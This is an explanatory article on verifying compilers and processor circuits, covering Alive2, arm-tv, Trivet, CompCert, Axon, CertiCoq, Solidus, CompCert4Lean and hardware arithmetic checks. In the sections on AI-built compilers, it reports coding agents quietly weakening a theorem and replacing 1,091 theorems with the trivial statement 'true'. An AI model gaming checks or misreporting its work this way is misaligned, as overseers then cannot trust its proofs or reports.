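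Ordinary programs were much harder to check than the test suite. The team compiled five, including the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite, and checked about 24,000 pairs of functions that optimisation had changed. Alive2 proved 22% of them correct and found 84 violations, most of them caused by the unsafe replacement of `select` with "and". Another 22% timed out after a minute, and just over half used features Alive2 didn't support. Allowing five minutes instead of one raised the number of proofs by less than 5%.

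LLVM's developers now use Alive2 routinely. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 900 issues in the project's bug tracker link to Alive2's web version. According to the slides for Berger and colleagues' talk, more than 1,300 changes to LLVM mention Alive2 as evidence of correctness, and it has found hundreds of bugs. GCC has had at least one similar tool, a simple checker described in *GCC Translation Validation* (2022), which found a few bugs when its developer ran it on GCC's test suites.

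### From the IR to machine code

Alive2 checks only optimisations within the IR. LLVM's backend, which turns IR into machine instructions, has about a million lines of code and also does many optimisations. Berger and his co-authors built arm-tv to check the backend for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use.

After the backend compiles a function, arm-tv translates the Arm instructions back into LLVM IR. LLVM's optimiser simplifies this version, and a modified Alive2 checks whether it refines the original. The translation must preserve the processor's behaviour exactly. For instance, division by zero is undefined in LLVM IR but not on an Arm processor, so arm-tv adds an explicit test for it. It also gives arbitrary contents to every register that the function must not rely on, so the solver can choose values that expose an error.

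The team wrote rules for about 1,400 instructions by hand, in 8,100 lines of code, and testing revealed many mistakes in them. They also generated rules from Arm's published formal model. This took 2,000 lines, and the result was almost entirely right from the start.

Because arm-tv uses LLVM's optimiser as a step in the check, it relies on one part of the compiler to test another. An early version avoided this but became too complicated. A few alarms have come from bugs in the optimiser rather than the backend, and an optimiser bug could in principle also hide a real error.

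One bug that arm-tv found could have been a security hole. The IR loaded a list of 16 bytes from memory, replaced the byte at position `idx`, and stored the list again. If `idx` is 16 or more, the new list is poison. The backend compiled this to a single instruction that writes one byte at the list's address plus `idx`, so an `idx` of 16 or more overwrites data outside the list. Poison allows the list to have any contents, but it doesn't allow changes to other memory. The repaired compiler uses only the lowest four bits of `idx`, which keeps the write inside the list. An ordinary test would catch such a bug only if it used an out-of-range position and somebody noticed the damage outside the list.

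The paper reports 46 miscompilation bugs, 41 of them fixed, though its list contains only 45, with 39 marked as fixed. The total of 46 replaces the 40 given in the abstract on the website of SPLASH (2025), the conference where the team presented the work. The team found most of the bugs by running arm-tv on randomly generated or altered programs, as time allowed, over more than three years. A few came from LLVM's test suite.

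The team also ran arm-tv on 87,738 functions from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmark programs, and found no miscompilations. That is mildly reassuring about everyday code, but 40% of those checks timed out, compared with 3.1% on LLVM's test suite. Berger and colleagues had hoped to give makers of safety-critical software a push-button check on each new version of the compiler, but they say they haven't achieved that yet.

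A validator built for one program can be more thorough. seL4 is a small operating system kernel with formal proofs of correctness, but a proof about C code doesn't carry over to the binary if the compiler translates the code incorrectly. *Language-Parametric Compiler Validation with Application to LLVM* (2021) points out that seL4's developers therefore needed a custom check of the compilation. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, presents a tool that validates the kernel's translation from C to Arm machine code. The tool has to handle only the features and optimisations that occur in seL4. Combined with the existing proofs, it links the kernel's specification to the instructions the processor runs.

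### Where solvers give up

Alive2 has three limits that more computing time doesn't remove. It handles a loop by writing out a fixed number of passes, so it can miss a bug that appears only in later passes. One of the two loop bugs it missed in the test on known bugs needed about 65,000 passes to appear. It also checks one bit width at a time, so a proof for 32-bit integers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. Finally, some formulas are too hard for the solver.

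Formulas that are hard for the solver can look trivial to a person. For unsigned integers, (x / y) × y ≤ x always holds because the division rounds down. Liao and colleagues gave Alive2 a rewrite that replaces this comparison with `true` for 32-bit numbers, and Alive2 had not finished checking it after two hours. The solver turns multiplication and division into large circuits of true-or-false operations, and the simple algebraic reason is hard to recover from them.

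Their own tool, Trivet, released in September 2026, has a language model, GPT-5.5, write proofs in Lean instead. An ordinary program first generates the theorem, splits it into cases according to where undefined behaviour can occur, and proves the routine cases. The model proves the rest. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and Trivet rejects it if the model has changed the theorem, left a gap or added assumptions. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample. It only has to propose concrete numbers, and Trivet then uses them to build a Lean proof that refinement fails.

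This is the division of labour that Pnueli and his co-authors had in mind, with a language model as the analyser. A bad suggestion from the model wastes time but can't produce a false verdict, as long as Trivet's Lean definitions of LLVM's instructions are right. Trivet took under six minutes to prove the rewrite that Alive2 couldn't.

Trivet decided 147 of 148 rewrites drawn from LLVM's GitHub repository or adapted from ones there. It proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Sixty of the loop-free rewrites had fixed bit widths, so Alive2 could attempt them too, with a limit of two hours each:

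| Loop-free, fixed-width rewrites | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 valid, chosen as easy for Alive2 | 15 proved, median 463 seconds | 15 proved, under 1 second each |
| 15 valid, chosen as hard for solvers | 15 proved, median 492 seconds | 5 proved, median 941 seconds |
| 30 invalid, half easy and half hard | 30 refuted, median 46 seconds | 29 refuted, median 0.1 seconds |

The researchers deliberately made half of the set hard, so Alive2's 20 proofs out of 30 don't indicate how often it succeeds in normal use. Alive2 is hundreds of times faster than Trivet on easy cases, so it makes sense to try it first and use Trivet for the cases Alive2 can't finish. Trivet's loop-free proofs cost about $1.50 each on average, and refutations about 8 cents. When the model had to write whole proofs without the generated outline, it proved only 47 of the 60 valid loop-free cases, at about nine times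 the cost.

Another 60 loop-free rewrites did not specify a bit width, which Alive2 can't handle. Trivet decided all of them, and each proof covers every permitted width at once, much as the argument about the top two bits does for `x * 2 / 2`.

In each of the remaining 28 rewrites, the source has a single loop, with no branches or other loops inside it, and the target has no loop. In one example, the source divides n by a, then repeatedly subtracts b from the result and counts the subtractions, while the target computes n / (a × b) directly. To prove the two equivalent for any number of passes, the model had to find an equation that stays true throughout the loop, as Necula's validator did. The model's equation was that the number of subtractions done so far, plus the number still to come, equals n / (a × b) rounded down.

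Trivet proved all 14 valid loop rewrites and refuted 13 of the 14 invalid ones. The one it left undecided substitutes the product x × n for a loop that adds x to a total n times. This rewrite is wrong when n is zero and x is poison, because the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the product is poison. The model did not find that case in its five attempts.

Trivet can't yet check optimisations that turn one loop into another, as many common ones do, for example by moving a calculation out of the loop or processing several elements at once. It also handles only integer instructions that don't access memory, so it can't yet help with the pointer-heavy functions on which arm-tv often runs out of time.

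## How is a whole compiler proved correct in advance?

Translation validation has to run again for every compilation, and if the validator times out, that compilation remains unverified. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its output refines its input for every program it compiles, so its developers need to prove this only once.

The first compiler proof, published in 1967, covered only the translation of arithmetic expressions. Xavier Leroy and his collaborators at INRIA, a French research institute, extended the idea to a usable C compiler, CompCert. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version that translates a large subset of C into assembly for PowerPC, a processor family popular in aircraft. The translation takes 14 passes and goes through eight intermediate languages.

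### What CompCert's theorem promises

The theorem is about a program's observable behaviour. This means its inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading outside an array. In plain words, the theorem is:

If the compiler turns source program S into compiled program C, and S runs with behaviour B without going wrong, then C also runs with behaviour B.

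The theorem doesn't cover source programs that go wrong or programs the compiler refuses to compile, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy it. Leroy leaves the problem of needless rejections to ordinary testing, since a user who gets an error message at least knows that something failed.

The theorem guarantees that C does whatever S does, whereas refinement requires that S allow everything C does. For CompCert the two are equivalent because its languages are deterministic, so C has only one possible behaviour for the same inputs. If that behaviour matches S's, C can't also do something S didn't allow. Leroy chose this direction because the proof can then follow the source program one step at a time.

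To make C deterministic, the team had to settle details the C standard leaves open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. They also defined the result of signed overflow, so in CompCert's version of C, `x + 1 > x` is false when `x` is at its maximum, and replacing it with `true` would be a bug.

Every other language in the chain needed a formal meaning too. The team wrote rules for how each kind of instruction changes the state of a running program, which consists of the program's current position, registers, memory, and unfinished function calls. Under the rule for addition, for example, the sum goes into a given register, the position moves to the next instruction, and everything else stays the same. The definition of C took about 1,100 lines, and those of the intermediate languages took 300 to 600 each. The team could then prove each pass correct separately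 and chain the results.

### Matching two programs step by step

The proof for each pass is a simulation. It starts with a matching relation, which defines when the states of the original and transformed programs correspond. Necula's validator infers such a relation for one program at a time, but the relation in this proof has to cover every program the pass might receive. The prover shows that the two programs start in matching states, and that whenever the original takes a step from a matching state, the transformed program can take one or more steps with the same inputs and outputs and reach a matching state again. By induction, the programs stay matched however long they run.

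Most of the thought goes into choosing the relation, as register allocation shows. Before this pass, a program can use as many temporary variables as it likes. Afterwards it has to use the processor's few registers, so several variables may share one. Suppose `c` is the result of this calculation, and the compiler puts `a`, `b` and `c` all in register `r3`:

```
b = a + 1              r3 = r3 + 1
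c = b * 2       →      r3 = r3 * 2
```

An obvious relation would be that every variable has the same value as its register. If `a` starts at 5, the two programs run like this:

| Moment | Original program | Variable still needed | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a = 5 | a | 5 |
| After the addition | a = 5, b = 6 | b | 6 |
| After the multiplication | a = 5, b = 6, c = 12 | c | 12 |

The obvious relation fails after the addition, when `a` is 5 and `r3` is 6. But the program never reads `a` again, so the mismatch is harmless. CompCert's relation requires agreement only for live variables, those whose current value the program may still use. Both steps preserve this relation for any starting value. Before the addition, `r3` equals `a`, so afterwards it holds `a + 1`, which is `b`, the only live variable. The multiplication then leaves `b * 2` in `r3`, which is `c`.

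Now suppose the second instruction is `c = b * a`. Then `a` is still live after the addition, so it can't share a register with `b`. If the compiler made them share `r3`, the compiled program would calculate 6 × 6 = 36 instead of 6 × 5 = 30. The proof would fail at the addition, because `r3` would have to equal both `a` and `b`.

Leroy writes that once the relation is right, the rest is a routine check of each kind of instruction. In register allocation, each step of the source program matches exactly one step of the target program. Other passes need several target steps for one source step, as when four machine instructions replace `x / 3`.

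### What the proof cost and whether it worked

This version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Of those lines, 14% are the compiler itself, 10% define the languages, and 76% are proof. The compiler does fewer optimisations than GCC. On a small set of test programs, its code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code and about 12% slower than GCC's code at the `-O2` optimisation level.

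*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provides outside evidence. It describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs so that testers can compare the results from different compilers. The team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including CompCert.

The wrong-code bugs in CompCert came from outside the proof. Six were in its unproved front end, which prepares C source code for the proved passes. In one of them, CompCert compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to 0. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the answer should be 1, but CompCert had not treated the comparison as signed. Two more problems arose because the formal description of PowerPC assembly omitted the 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced numbers over that limit, and the assembler rejected the code. Partly in response to the front-end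 bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types.

Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert's development version of early 2011 and found no wrong-code errors. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found none. They had found bugs in the middle passes of every other compiler, which CompCert's developers had proved correct in their own compiler.

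CompCert does fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places for such bugs. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Csmith found two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM that appeared even with optimisation turned off. The result also covers only the kinds of program Csmith could generate, which at the time contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers.

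CompCert now has users in safety-critical industries. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose developers compile its C code with CompCert and strictly avoid the extensions that the proof doesn't cover.

CompCert's proof stops at assembly language, and an ordinary assembler and linker produce the machine code. CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the functional language ML, is proved correct down to machine code. In *CakeML* (2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues also ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant. This gave them an executable compiler that the proof covers, so they did not have to trust another compiler to build it.

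### Proving the checker instead of the optimiser

Even CompCert has some unproved code within its proved passes. Leroy's team did not verify the heuristic that assigns variables to registers. Instead, they wrote a small checker for its output and proved the checker correct. The checker confirms, among other things, that variables have different registers if they are live at the same time and may hold different values. If the check fails, compilation stops.

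Leroy points out that this works for any pass, or even for a whole compiler. Anyone can turn an unproved compiler into a verified one by adding a validator that is proved to accept only correct translations, and returning an error whenever the validator rejects the compiler's output.

Validation is easier if the optimiser records what it did. In credible compilation, a form of translation validation that Martin Rinard proposed in 1999, each optimisation pass produces a certificate along with the new program. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler built this way. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, wrote the whole compiler in Lean, including the proofs, under Rinard's supervision.

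Axon compiles a small language modelled on Fortran. Its basic path, from source to a simple intermediate representation and then to Arm assembly, has a full proof. Between those two steps, unproved optimisation passes can rewrite the program. Each pass must supply a certificate that works as a matching relation for that one program. It pairs each instruction in the new program with one in the old and lists equations that should hold there, such as "`k` is 4" or "`b` has the same value in both programs". It also records which steps of the old program correspond to each step of the new one.

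The checker confirms that the equations still hold after each step. If they don't, Axon discards the pass's output and continues with the program it had before. A faulty optimisation can therefore make the compiled program slower but not incorrect. Because the basic path doesn't depend on any certificate, the agent could also prove that Axon produces assembly for every well-formed program. This rules out a compiler that satisfies its correctness theorem by rejecting every program.

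The checker is about 1,000 lines of code with more than 4,500 lines of proof, while all the optimisations together come to about 1,350 lines. The extra work is worthwhile when the optimisations change. The agent once suggested a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in registers and implemented it within minutes. The rule made some programs run up to 1.85 times as fast. No proof had to change, and Rinard did not read the code.

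### Using an optimisation that is sometimes wrong

Axon could even make safe use of an optimisation that was unsound. The pass in question moves constant assignments out of loops. An early version assumed that if a loop assigns a constant to a variable, the variable has that value throughout the loop. For a temporary variable `k` that the program uses only inside the loop, this is often fine:

```
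while (...) {                  k = 4;
  k = 4;                →      while (...) {
  a = a + k;                     a = a + k;
}                              }
```

But suppose the loop goes on to set `k` to 7 and use it again:

```
while (...) {                  k = 4;
  k = 4;                       while (...) {
  a = a + k;            →        a = a + k;
  k = 7;                         k = 7;
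  b = b + k;                     b = b + k;
}                              }
```

From the second pass through the loop onwards, the new program adds 7 to `a` instead of 4. To justify the change, the certificate has to include the equation "`k` is 4" at the top of every pass. The checker follows the assignment `k = 7` to the end of the loop, where the equation no longer holds, and rejects the certificate. In the first example the equation holds, so Axon keeps the faster version. The compiler can therefore use the optimisation in the common case without anyone having to work out exactly when it is safe.

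The checker can also reject correct optimisations. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, reports running Axon on thousands of random programs to look for rejected certificates. In the first and most productive round of tests, 13 repairs eliminated the rejections. Seven of them changed the checker, which had, for example, required a certificate for branches that could never run. Each change to the checker needed an update to its proof, which the agent also wrote.

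### Certificates or full proofs?

Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, measured how much effort certificates save. He had Claude Code implement the same optimisations in Axon twice, once with certificates and once with a full proof:

| Optimisation | With certificates | With a full proof |
|---|---|---|
| Removing code that can never run | 18 minutes, 1 prompt | 5 hours 58 minutes, 21 prompts, 4,348 lines of proof |
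| Extending it to remove assignments that are never read | 1 hour 5 minutes, 7 prompts | 8 hours 11 minutes, 37 prompts, 8,158 lines of proof |
| Working out constants in advance | 1 hour 10 minutes, 15 prompts | 9 hours 40 minutes, 59 prompts, 6,131 lines of proof |

The times cover the agent's work and its exchanges with Rinard. In total, the full proofs took about nine times as long as the certificates. However, the agent had to extend the checker during the certificate work, which took almost four hours and 791 new lines of proof. Including that time lowers the ratio to about 3.7. The saving should grow as more optimisations use the same checker.

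The proved optimisations were also slower to run, because the agent chose simpler algorithms that were easier to reason about. On the largest benchmark, the proved version of the constant optimisation took 4.1 seconds, while the version that used a certificate took 0.43 seconds, nearly all of it spent checking the certificate. On the smallest benchmarks, the proved version was faster because it had no certificate to check. These results support the usual practice of proving simple passes directly and using checkers for complicated ones.

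Axon is still far from competing with ordinary compilers on speed. In Rinard's benchmarks, its optimised code took on average 2.18 times as long to run as code from GCC's Fortran compiler at `-O2`. Axon took 103 seconds to compile the largest benchmark, while the Fortran compiler took 0.14 seconds.

### What AI has changed about the cost

Axon took 34 days and has 38,188 lines of Lean, of which 30,997 are theorems and proofs. CompCert's first version was about the same size and took three person-years, but C is much harder to compile than Axon's language, which has no pointers or user-defined functions. Rinard also thinks the agent's training data almost certainly included earlier verified compilers.

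CertiCoq, a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language, offers a closer comparison. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Code to prove one CertiCoq pass correct. The pass gives every intermediate result a name, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `r = g(x)` followed by `f(r)`. She had once tried the proof by hand and set it aside as too complex and time-consuming. The agent produced 7,783 lines of proof in about 96 hours. It based them on a 5,294-line proof that human experts had written over several months for a related pass.

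Those months included inventing the proof technique, which the agent only had to adapt. The agent's first attempt, to finish an abandoned partial proof, stalled. It succeeded after Paraskevopoulou started again and told it to follow the finished proof. She also broke the work into stages, explained some of the reasoning in plain language and corrected the main theorem. The agent's first version of that theorem didn't allow for arbitrary code after the translated fragment, so it couldn't be used to combine fragments into a whole program. She caught another theorem that the agent had weakened without saying so, and fixed two proof steps by hand. She did not record her own hours, so the 96 hours can't be compared directly with the months of human work.

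The proof at first covered only programs that finish. The usual technique for programs that run forever relies on the translated program taking at least as many steps as the original, but this pass can reduce the number of steps. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Paraskevopoulou reports that she has since used language models to extend the proof to programs that never finish.

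Solidus, a planned compiler for Solidity, is a larger project with less human involvement. Solidity is the most popular language for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, describes the project. So far Paradigm has a back end that is proved correct, which takes the standard Solidity compiler's intermediate representation as its input. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, worked on it for over 1,700 hours at a cost of about $150,000, and no human read or wrote any of the code.

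People still had to decide which theorem to prove. The specification changed as the work went on, and Paradigm found that agents couldn't be trusted to judge which changes were acceptable. The human team also supplied a key idea for the proof. A smart contract can call other contracts, and the agents had spent days trying to prove the two programs equivalent in every state of a particular model of the outside world. The team suggested proving it for any outside world, as long as the same call from either program gets the same result. That theorem is stronger, but it was easier to prove because the proof no longer depended on the details of the outside world.

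Paradigm describes the code as unaudited and not ready for production. The proof guarantees that the back end's output is correct, but not that the back end can compile every program. The team uses tests to check that. On Paradigm's test suite, the programs compiled with this back end are almost three times as large as those from the standard compiler.

In the most ambitious of these projects, *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents translated the proved core of a recent version of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The original had grown to 149,038 lines, and the Lean version has 391,963. One expert directed the agents and finished in about six weeks. Of the expert's 1,071 messages and other interventions, 88.8% were about organising the work and only three gave technical direction. Much of the organising was to ensure that the agents translated definitions and theorems faithfully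 before starting the proofs. The first audit found 1,091 theorems that the agents had replaced with the trivial statement "true".

The agents had all of CompCert to work from, so the project doesn't show that they could have designed it. But they could improve it. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make the Lean compiler produce faster code, and another 24 to do the same for the Rocq original, with the requirement that it keep the correctness theorem intact in both. Across 29 small programs, code from the improved Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert, compared with 2.3% less for the improved Rocq version. The agent completed 106 fully proved variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq, so it had more chances to find a good one in Lean. With only one run in each language, the experiment can't establish how much of the difference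 is due to Lean.

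## How is a circuit proved right for every input?

A proof about compiled code assumes that the processor executes each instruction as the ISA specifies. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium found that its division instruction sometimes returned wrong results. In the best-known example, given in MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, the chip computed 4195835 / 3145727 as 1.33373906 instead of 1.33382044. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the faulty processors.

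### The Pentium's missing table entries

The Pentium divides in base four, much as people do long division in base ten. At each step it picks a quotient digit q, subtracts q times the divisor d from the remainder p, and multiplies what is left by four:

next p = 4 × (p − q × d)

The digits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of the usual 0 to 3. To divide 1.875 by 1, for example, the chip picks 2, then −1, then 2, which gives 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875. With negative digits allowed, two different digits will often both work, so the chip doesn't need to compare the full numbers. It can look up q in a table, using only the first few bits of p and d.

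*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains how large the remainder p can be relative to the divisor d. The quotient digits still to come can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which is 8/3, so p must stay between −8/3 and 8/3 of d. A valid digit q brings p − q × d to within 2/3 of d, and multiplying by four brings it back to within 8/3, so if the limit holds at one step, it holds at the next. When p is just under 8/3 of d, the only valid digit is 2, but a defective Pentium sometimes used 0. The next remainder was then about ten times d, too large for later digits to correct.

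The table has 2,048 cells, one for each combination of four bits of the divisor and seven bits of the remainder. Some cells correspond to remainders too large to occur. Intel filled these with 0, but it misplaced the border between them and the cells that need a 2. Intel said a faulty script had dropped five entries. For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an engineer read the table off the chip's transistors under a microscope and counted 16 missing entries, 11 of which never affect a result. The missing cells follow a line that is slightly too low, which suggests a mathematical mistake rather than a copying error. Intel fixed the table by putting 2 in every unused cell, which also let it remove about a third of the circuit's terms.

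Only about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, even though five of the 2,048 cells are harmful. Edelman proves that a division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it. The divisor, when scaled to lie between 1 and 2, must also have 1s in its fifth to tenth binary places, as 3145727 does (in binary it is 10 followed by twenty 1s). The first eight base-four digits of the quotient are always right, so even a wrong answer looks plausible. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, quotes a Pentium owner who tried about 25 billion random divisions and found only a few errors. Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who made the bug public, found it because his sums of reciprocals of prime numbers didn't agree.

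Testing every table entry might not have helped either. Edelman quotes the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt's point that people will not write a test for an entry they believe is unreachable.

A proof only has to consider one step of the division. For each cell in the table, an engineer checks whether any partial remainder p and divisor d that lead to that cell could push the next remainder past the limit. If none can, then by induction the remainder stays within the limit in every division, however many steps it takes. Randal Bryant showed in 1995 how to check a division table this way automatically. The check must account for cells that no division reaches, or it will reject a correct table.

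### Comparing two circuits with a solver

Engineers usually already have a circuit they trust and want to know whether a faster or smaller one does the same thing. In equivalence checking, they join the two circuits into one, called a miter, and feed both the same inputs. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, compares each pair of corresponding outputs, and an OR gate combines the results. The miter outputs 1 exactly when the circuits disagree, so engineers use a SAT solver to check whether any input makes it output 1.

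Take a one-bit adder, which adds the bits a and b and a carry c from the column to the right. It must pass on a carry of its own when at least two of the three bits are 1. Here are two ways to compute that carry:

1. (a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)
2. (a and b) or (c and (a xor b))

The solver looks for values of a, b and c that make the formulas differ. Three cases cover everything:

| a and b | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Miter |
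|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | c | c | 0 |
| both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The miter is always 0, so the circuits are equivalent. If a designer had left "b and c" out of formula 1, the solver would have returned the counterexample a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, where the carry should be 1 but is 0.

For circuits with many thousands of gates, a direct search often takes too long. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, called sweeping. The checker first runs both circuits on random inputs and notes which internal wires carry the same value as each other in every run. It then works from the inputs towards the outputs, trying to prove each pair of these wires equal and merging the pairs it proves. Each merger makes the next proof easier. If enough wires match, little is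 left to prove at the outputs.

When circuits have registers, the checker can treat each register's current value as an extra input and its next value as an extra output, so it only has to compare the two designs over a single clock cycle. This works if the designs have matching registers. Sequential equivalence checking doesn't need matching registers, but its search is harder because it has to follow the circuits over many cycles. Paruthi reports in *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* that IBM's designers use it when they move logic across registers or switch off idle parts of a chip to save power. Instead of repeating lengthy simulations, they can then prove that the change did not affect the outputs. Together, IBM's formal methods found hundreds of bugs on the POWER7 processor.

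### Why multipliers defeat the solver

Multiplication in hardware resembles the method taught in school. The circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, arranges the results in rows, and adds up the rows. For two 64-bit numbers, the rows contain 4,096 bits in total. Designers can group the additions in many ways, and the fastest groupings are irregular. Two correct multipliers may therefore have few internal wires that always carry the same value, so sweeping can merge little. The solver must handle long chains of XOR gates in which changing any one input changes the result.

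Chen, Zhang and their co-authors report that modern SAT solvers could not prove within 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers always produce the same middle output bit. Another method took four minutes, but its memory use doubles with each additional input bit. In tests for *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), the baseline solver solved none of four problems of this kind. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. If a solver splits such a comparison into two parts, it needs a formula containing the information about one part that is required to reason about the other, and for a natural class of splits this formula must be very large.

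Engineers can test a circuit on every pair of 16-bit inputs, but not on every pair of 32-bit inputs. *RTLScout* (2026), in which AI agents optimise circuits, used equivalence checking on its best designs, except for two 32-bit multipliers, where it relied on simulation with a million inputs.

Term rewriting gets around the problem by treating groups of gates as arithmetic again. The main building block of a fast multiplier takes three numbers, x, y and z, and produces two numbers, s and c. Each bit of s is the XOR of the three bits in that column, and each bit of c is the carry from formula 1 above. These outputs always satisfy

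s + 2c = x + y + z.

For example, 5, 3 and 6 are 101, 011 and 110 in binary. Every column contains two 1s, so s is 000 and c is 111, or 7. Then s + 2c is 0 + 2 × 7 = 14, which equals 5 + 3 + 6.

A multiplier uses layers of these blocks to reduce its many rows to two, which an ordinary adder adds. The rewriting program starts from those last two rows and works backwards. Wherever it finds s + 2c from the same block, it substitutes x + y + z. After the last substitution, only the sum of the original rows is left, whichever order the designer chose for the additions. The program never tests particular input values, and the amount of work depends mainly on the number of blocks.

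Manjrekar (2025), in *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books*, describes a tool at Arm that proves the adding stage of 64-bit multipliers correct in under a second. Temel and Hunt (2021), in *Sound and Automated Verification of Real-World RTL Multipliers*, verify whole multipliers, including ones that return only part of the product or add another number to it. Their rewriting program takes seconds for 64-bit multipliers and about five minutes for 1,024-bit ones. They report that general-purpose solvers stop being practical at about 12 bits. The program has itself been proved correct in ACL2, a theorem prover popular with hardware engineers.

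The program has to recognise the blocks, and synthesis software can obscure them by merging gates across their borders. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to predict which multiplier design an optimised netlist came from. It then takes a proved multiplier of that design from a library and uses a SAT solver to check that the netlist is equivalent to it. If the prediction is right, the two circuits are similar enough in structure for the check to succeed. A wrong prediction only wastes time, as with Trivet's language model. On the paper's benchmarks, this method was about 13 times as fast as existing ones that combine algebra with SAT solving.

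### Proving a division algorithm

Rewriting works on multipliers because they are built from a few standard blocks. Division is harder to automate, and people have usually written the main argument themselves. In an early industrial case in 1995, J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used ACL2 to prove the correctness of the core of floating-point division on the AMD K5, a competitor of the Pentium.

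The K5 divides with a short program stored in the chip. To compute p / d, it looks up a rough value r for 1 / d and improves it twice with the formula

new r = r × (2 − d × r).

If d × r is 1 − e, where e is a small error, then d times the new r is (1 − e) × (1 + e), or 1 − e², so an error of one part in a thousand becomes one part in a million. The program then uses r to calculate the quotient in four pieces and adds them.

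The algebra alone is not enough, because the K5 rounds after every operation. The proof must also account for all the rounding errors and show that they never change the final answer. The theorem is that the result is the exact quotient, correctly rounded, for every pair of numbers the instruction accepts. Each number can have 80 bits, so there are up to 2^160 pairs.

This theorem is about the division program and assumes that the circuits the program uses to add and multiply are correct. Later work also covered circuits. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) cites David Russinoff's ACL2 proofs of arithmetic units at AMD and John Harrison's proofs of division and other functions for Intel.

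Manjrekar describes Arm's current method for arithmetic circuits, which combines the theorem prover ACL2 with equivalence checking. An engineer writes a model of the circuit in a restricted form of C++, and a commercial equivalence checker proves that the RTL matches it. Another program translates the model into ACL2, where the engineer proves that it computes the right mathematical function. The model has to resemble the circuit closely enough for the equivalence checker, but the ACL2 proof is easier if the model is more abstract. Arm's rewriting tool eases this conflict by letting ACL2 quickly handle models that copy the circuit's adders exactly.

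### Running a circuit on variables

By 2022, Intel had relied mainly on symbolic simulation for over twenty years to verify the part of its Core processors that does the calculations (Kaivola and Bar Kama, 2022, *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation*). An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each input and works out the value on every wire. A symbolic simulator puts variables on the inputs instead. If a and b enter an AND gate, the output wire carries the formula "a and b". At the end of the run, each output holds a formula that covers all possible inputs, and the engineer compares it with the specification.

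Intel's simulator stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams, graphs in which each node tests one variable and every path ends at 0 or 1. If the variables always come in the same order, two formulas for the same function have identical diagrams. The two carry formulas above produce the same diagram, so comparing them takes no search. But a bad order can make a diagram enormous, and the diagrams for the middle bits of a product are enormous in every order.

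To keep diagrams small, the simulator can also use a value X, which means "unknown". Suppose a circuit outputs p if a control signal is 1 and q if it is 0. To check the first case, an engineer sets the control to 1, makes p a variable and sets q to X. The output is p, which proves the case for both values of q without using a variable for q. If too much information is missing, X reaches the output and the check is inconclusive, but using X can't produce a false proof.

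### What Intel proved about the Core i7, and what it missed

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes Intel's largest published project of this kind. A Core i7 breaks each machine instruction into simpler microinstructions, and the execution cluster carries out the calculations for all of them. The team wrote a formal specification for each of more than 2,700 microinstructions and proved that the cluster's RTL meets it.

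Engineers could prove most microinstructions correct by direct symbolic simulation, but for multiplication and division they had to split the circuit into stages and prove each stage separately. Each proof also assumed that the cluster's control logic was in a sensible state. To justify this assumption, the team found about 800 conditions and proved that they hold after the chip starts up and that every clock cycle preserves them. The team also turned its assumptions about the rest of the chip into automatic checks in simulations of the whole processor. These checks showed that many of the assumptions needed correcting.

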